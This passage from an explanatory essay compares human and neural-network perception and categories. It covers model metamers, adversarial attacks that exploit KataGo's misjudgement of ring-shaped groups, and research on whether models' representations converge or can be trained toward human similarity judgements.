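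No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, but vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently human-like. Among models trained only to classify images, convolutional networks, which include ResNet-50, made more human-like errors than vision transformers under moderate distortion but less human-like ones under severe distortion.

The two measures, whether errors fell on the same pictures and whether the wrong answers matched, sometimes gave different results. With strongly reduced contrast, people tended to fail on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. With strong blur, people gave the same wrong answers as each other much more often than models gave those answers. With moderate distortions, several models matched people's wrong answers almost as often as other people did, so models make some of the same mistakes as people.

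Only four people judged the pictures in each condition, so the human level is an estimate, and the models included none of the large chatbots of 2026. But the result answers one of Firestone's concerns, because it compares people and models on pictures that people find about equally hard.

### Images that are equivalent only to a model

Another way to find differences is to look for pictures that a model cannot tell apart. *MAME*, a paper on finding metamers with human feedback, explains that these are inputs that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. Colour screens rely on human metamers, since a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light.

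A model metamer matches a natural input at some stage inside a network. If x is a photograph, x′ is another image and h gives the outputs of one layer, x′ is a metamer of x at that layer when

h(x′) ≈ h(x)

In an ordinary feedforward network, the later layers receive only these outputs, so an exact match also produces the same label and confidence. This condition is stricter than the one in Borji's attack on degraded photographs, which only had to preserve the label.

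*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare people with models of vision and hearing. People often could not recognise the models' metamers, even though the models processed them as equivalent to recognisable natural inputs. The models must therefore have invariances that people lack, meaning that they respond in the same way to inputs despite some differences that matter to people.

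The results with metamers are harder to explain by the answer options than those with fooling images, because the network's internal response to a metamer also matches its response to a real object. The limits of human eyesight may still explain part of the failure, because a network can use differences in pixel values too faint for people to see.

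## Do learned categories become more human as models improve?

Most comparisons of people with models were made at a single point in time, and many of the models tested are now old. Whether the gap between human and learned categories closes as models improve depends on what causes it. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which can all be partly true but make different predictions.

| Explanation | A result that would count against it |
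|---|---|
| Models were too small and their training data too uniform | Larger models with more varied data keep making errors that people avoid |
| Models use real patterns that people cannot perceive | The patterns fail on inputs from other sources, or only one type of network finds them |
| Models lack causal and everyday knowledge | Models that have this knowledge and use it still make the errors |
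| The world has a structure that all good learners discover | Better models do not become more alike, or become alike without becoming more like people |

### Scale and varied data

Newer models make several of the errors described earlier less often. The largest open models choose a pictured object over a conflicting word more often than people do. One very large vision transformer came close to matching people's preference for shape, and the best chatbots do about as well as ordinary people on SimpleBench's trick questions.

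More varied data should have this effect because it makes shortcuts less reliable. If a fifth of the malamutes in a dataset are photographed indoors and a fifth of the other dogs in snow, a classifier that relies on snow to recognise malamutes is right only 80% of the time, so training favours relying on the muzzle instead.

However, more varied training pictures weaken only the cues that vary. CLIP learned from a far wider range of pictures than ImageNet classifiers do, but Salvatore and colleagues found that its categories had about as many dimensions as an ordinary ResNet-50's, which had over 130,000. The two models' thresholds are not directly comparable, but there is no sign that CLIP's training brought its categories closer to the figure of about 20 dimensions for real photographs.

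Errors can also become rarer without becoming more human. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors on a test, 40 of which people would avoid, and a large model makes 20, 10 of which people would avoid. The large model makes 75% fewer errors that people would avoid, but they make up 50% of its errors, compared with 40% of the small model's. Users of the model will care most about the 75% drop, while a psychologist who wants to know whether its categories resemble ours will care more about the increased share.

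### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of whether skill removes such errors, because the best programs play far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

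In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour even on an expensive home computer.

The opponent plays badly by normal standards and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large ring-shaped groups of its own stones and lets the opponent capture them. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

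People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness, so the error must be very rare in normal play. KataGo's skill had made it rare, but an opponent that looked for it could still cause it in almost every game.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from such positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

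Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In each of nine rounds, an attacker looked for weaknesses in a program, and the program then trained against that attacker. They also built a new program on a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design of earlier networks caused the weaknesses. They trained new attackers against each program.

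| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91%, with a new trick |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they do not show how one attacker's success changes with search. More search did help KataGo against some of them. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the attacker with the 65% win rate won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attacker with the 81% win rate won 4% at 4,096 visits.

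Most of the successful attacks still used ring-shaped groups, with differences that people find minor. The programs learned to handle the rings in their training but did not generalise well to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to teach a beginner to defend against these attacks, so the programs' failures to do so are clear cases of non-human errors.

This is strong evidence that skill alone does not remove such errors. It is weaker evidence about whether varied data would, because KataGo practised almost entirely against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this self-play causes the errors, since a system that only meets its own style has little incentive to explore strange positions. The nine rounds added some variety, but it was mostly more kinds of ring.

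### Patterns that people cannot perceive

Some apparent errors may come from patterns that are real but invisible to us. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, starts from the relabelling experiment, in which networks learned useful cues from changes that people could not see. He argues that such a cue may be a discovery about the world or an artefact, a by-product of the method that still carries information.

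A lens flare is an artefact that helps to locate the light source in a photograph, but its shape depends on the lens, and nothing in the scene looks like it. Buckner also describes a forest on his cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had the aura nowhere else during his stay, so it predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

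His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. One can approximate a signal that jumps between −1 and 1 by adding up smooth waves:

(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

Next to each jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18. Adding more waves makes this peak narrower and moves it closer to the jump, but hardly lowers it. The peak locates the jump well but is a poor measure of the signal's height.

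A pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, may succeed partly because it uses patterns that span the whole molecule and that people cannot grasp.

A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman underlies this question. He defined something as "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald found so far has been both green and grue, so we cannot tell from observations alone which word to use for predictions. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, because some ways of grouping things helped our ancestors survive. That gives us reason to trust our categories for fruit and predators, but much less reason to trust them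 for protein folding, where a network with a different sense of similarity might do better.

Buckner suggests three ways to tell discoveries from artefacts:

- **Find the cause.** Early image generators produced faint checkerboard patterns. Engineers traced them to the way the networks enlarged images and could then reduce them.
- **Compare methods.** A pattern that very different methods find is less likely to be a by-product of one of them.
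- **Intervene.** If changing the pattern changes other things in the world as predicted, it is probably real.

The X-ray classifiers show why one of these tests is not enough. Many different networks could learn to recognise the hospital, so comparing networks would not have exposed the problem. Intervening by replacing the metal token in the corner of an X-ray would have exposed it, because the token does not affect whether the patient has pneumonia. The invisible cues in the relabelling experiment have passed only part of the second test. Several network designs could use them, but those designs had all learned from the same collection of photographs.

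Buckner also points out that there is usually no fact about what an artificially altered picture "really" shows. But in Go the rules decide who has won, so KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups was an error rather than an insight that people had missed.

### Causal and everyday knowledge

A person who knows what causes pneumonia knows that the token in the corner cannot be a sign of the disease, however well it predicts the diagnosis. This is the best argument that models lack causal knowledge, because such knowledge can rule out a shortcut even when all the training data favour it.

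The psychologist Gary Marcus has long defended this view. In *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, an early 2018 article in Scientific American, he said that a program can identify a dog's breed without recognizing that the person walks the dog and not the other way round. He called for AI design that is "about explanation, not just about pattern recognition". The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have made related arguments. Lake and his co-authors stress that people can learn from few examples partly because they already have a rough understanding of physics and of other people's minds.

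Follow-up experiments on the car-wash question suggest that the models often had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it, so the question supports Marcus's view less than it first appears to. A supporter of Marcus could reply that unapplied knowledge is not understanding, but that makes the claim harder to test. Newer chatbots are also much better at such questions, and they are still neural networks that learn from examples, so that progress does not seem to have required a wholly new design.

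Missing causal knowledge may explain many errors with pictures and everyday questions, but it can't explain all non-human errors. KataGo can compute the exact consequences of any move under the rules of Go, yet it still loses its ring-shaped groups, because its network evaluates the position incorrectly and this leads it to search the wrong continuations.

### Do good learners converge?

The most optimistic view is that good learners end up with the same categories because the world has that structure. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. To predict how a balloon full of gas will affect its surroundings, one needs its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the path of every molecule. If X stands for all the details, S for the summary and Y for something far away, then

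P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | S)

Some summaries contain everything an observer needs for prediction, so knowing the details as well adds nothing. If the same summaries work for every observer, people and machines that predict the world well should both learn them.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim about representations, the lists of numbers a model uses to describe its inputs. It argues that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It suggests three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and networks tend to find simple solutions.

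In an idealised world, they can show what the models would converge on. For certain learners, the similarity between two events a and b settles, apart from a constant, at

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If 10% of scenes contain snow, 2% contain skis and 1.5% contain both, snow and skis occur together 7.5 times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is log 7.5, or about 2.0. A model trained on pictures and another trained on text would arrive at the same number if pictures and text both recorded every event without loss.

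Real pictures and texts lose information. Huh and colleagues note that one can write "I believe in the freedom of speech" but hardly photograph it. They therefore measured how closely real models agree, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model places closest to it and the ten other captions that a language model places closest to its caption, then counted how many of the ten pictures matched the ten captions.

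Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is high.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence is a side effect of model size. On some measures, models with longer lists of numbers get higher scores even when they have nothing in common. Models with more layers also offer more chances of a good match when researchers report only the best pair of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recorded the scores that this produced. The corrected score is

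(observed score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold, which they set so that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed it. An observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

Before the correction, a measure that compares all the similarities at once had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability, and afterwards 0.45. The correlation for the measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are.

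However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the correction can itself remove a trend when applied to the best pair of layers. For one family of language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so models may be converging on distances after all.

They also re-examined *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which found that agreement on neighbours collapses in larger collections of pictures. At least part of the collapse occurs because the test becomes harder. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest to a tabby cat may include cats of any kind, but among a million they will all be very similar tabbies. Agreement stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

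Philosophical critics dispute what the alignment between models' representations shows. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the representations align but denies that this shows the models are approaching an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may reflect chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

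Models can agree with one another without agreeing with people, and for non-human errors this is the bigger problem. Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, which suggests that networks share cues people lack. Huh and colleagues also concede that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models more human-like even if learning about the world would not do so by itself.

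### The odd-one-out task

A simple way to compare a model's categories with human ones is to show three pictures and ask which does not belong. The remaining two are the pair the observer finds most similar. For a model, researchers calculate the similarity of each pair from its representations and take the picture outside the closest pair as its answer. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to features such as texture and background colour.

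*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that reweighting and recombining the numbers in a network's representations can substantially raise its agreement with people. The improvement carried over to new pictures. The networks must already have contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025, used this to retrain whole models:

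1. They adjusted the representations of a strong vision model to fit a large collection of human odd-one-out answers. This produced a "teacher".
2. They used the teacher to answer millions of new questions about ImageNet photographs, since collecting that many answers from people would have been too expensive.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's answers, including how sure it was of them.

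If p is the teacher's probability for each of the three possible pairs and q is the student's, the training program minimises

sum of p × log(p/q) + λ × squared change in the student's weights

The second part discourages the student from forgetting what it already does well. Training on probabilities also teaches the student which questions are difficult.

The team then tested the models on new questions answered by 473 people. The table shows how often the models gave the majority's answer. Guessing would match it a third of the time.

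| Type of question | Models before | Models after | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

On questions about broadly different things, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. A majority vote removes each person's quirks, so this does not make the models more human than people. The models' uncertainty also became more human. On these questions, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

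The models also became better at learning new categories from a single example of each, with accuracy rising in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that some errors come from categories organised differently from ours, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of errors caused by deliberate changes to pixels. Even with categories similar to ours, a model may still make errors on different pictures than people do.

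Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large general-purpose models, did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision models before retraining, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. Scale had therefore not closed the gap by 2025, although newer models may do better. The retraining taught the models nothing explicit about causes, so at least some robustness does not require causal knowledge.

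Models trained for different purposes had quite different representations before they were further trained on millions of human-like answers, and much more similar ones afterwards. If the structure of the world were enough to make good learners converge on human categories, the models should not have needed this extra training. A defender of convergence can reply that they were still too small or too specialised. To test that, one could give the same questions to successive generations of models without the extra training and see whether their agreement with people rises.
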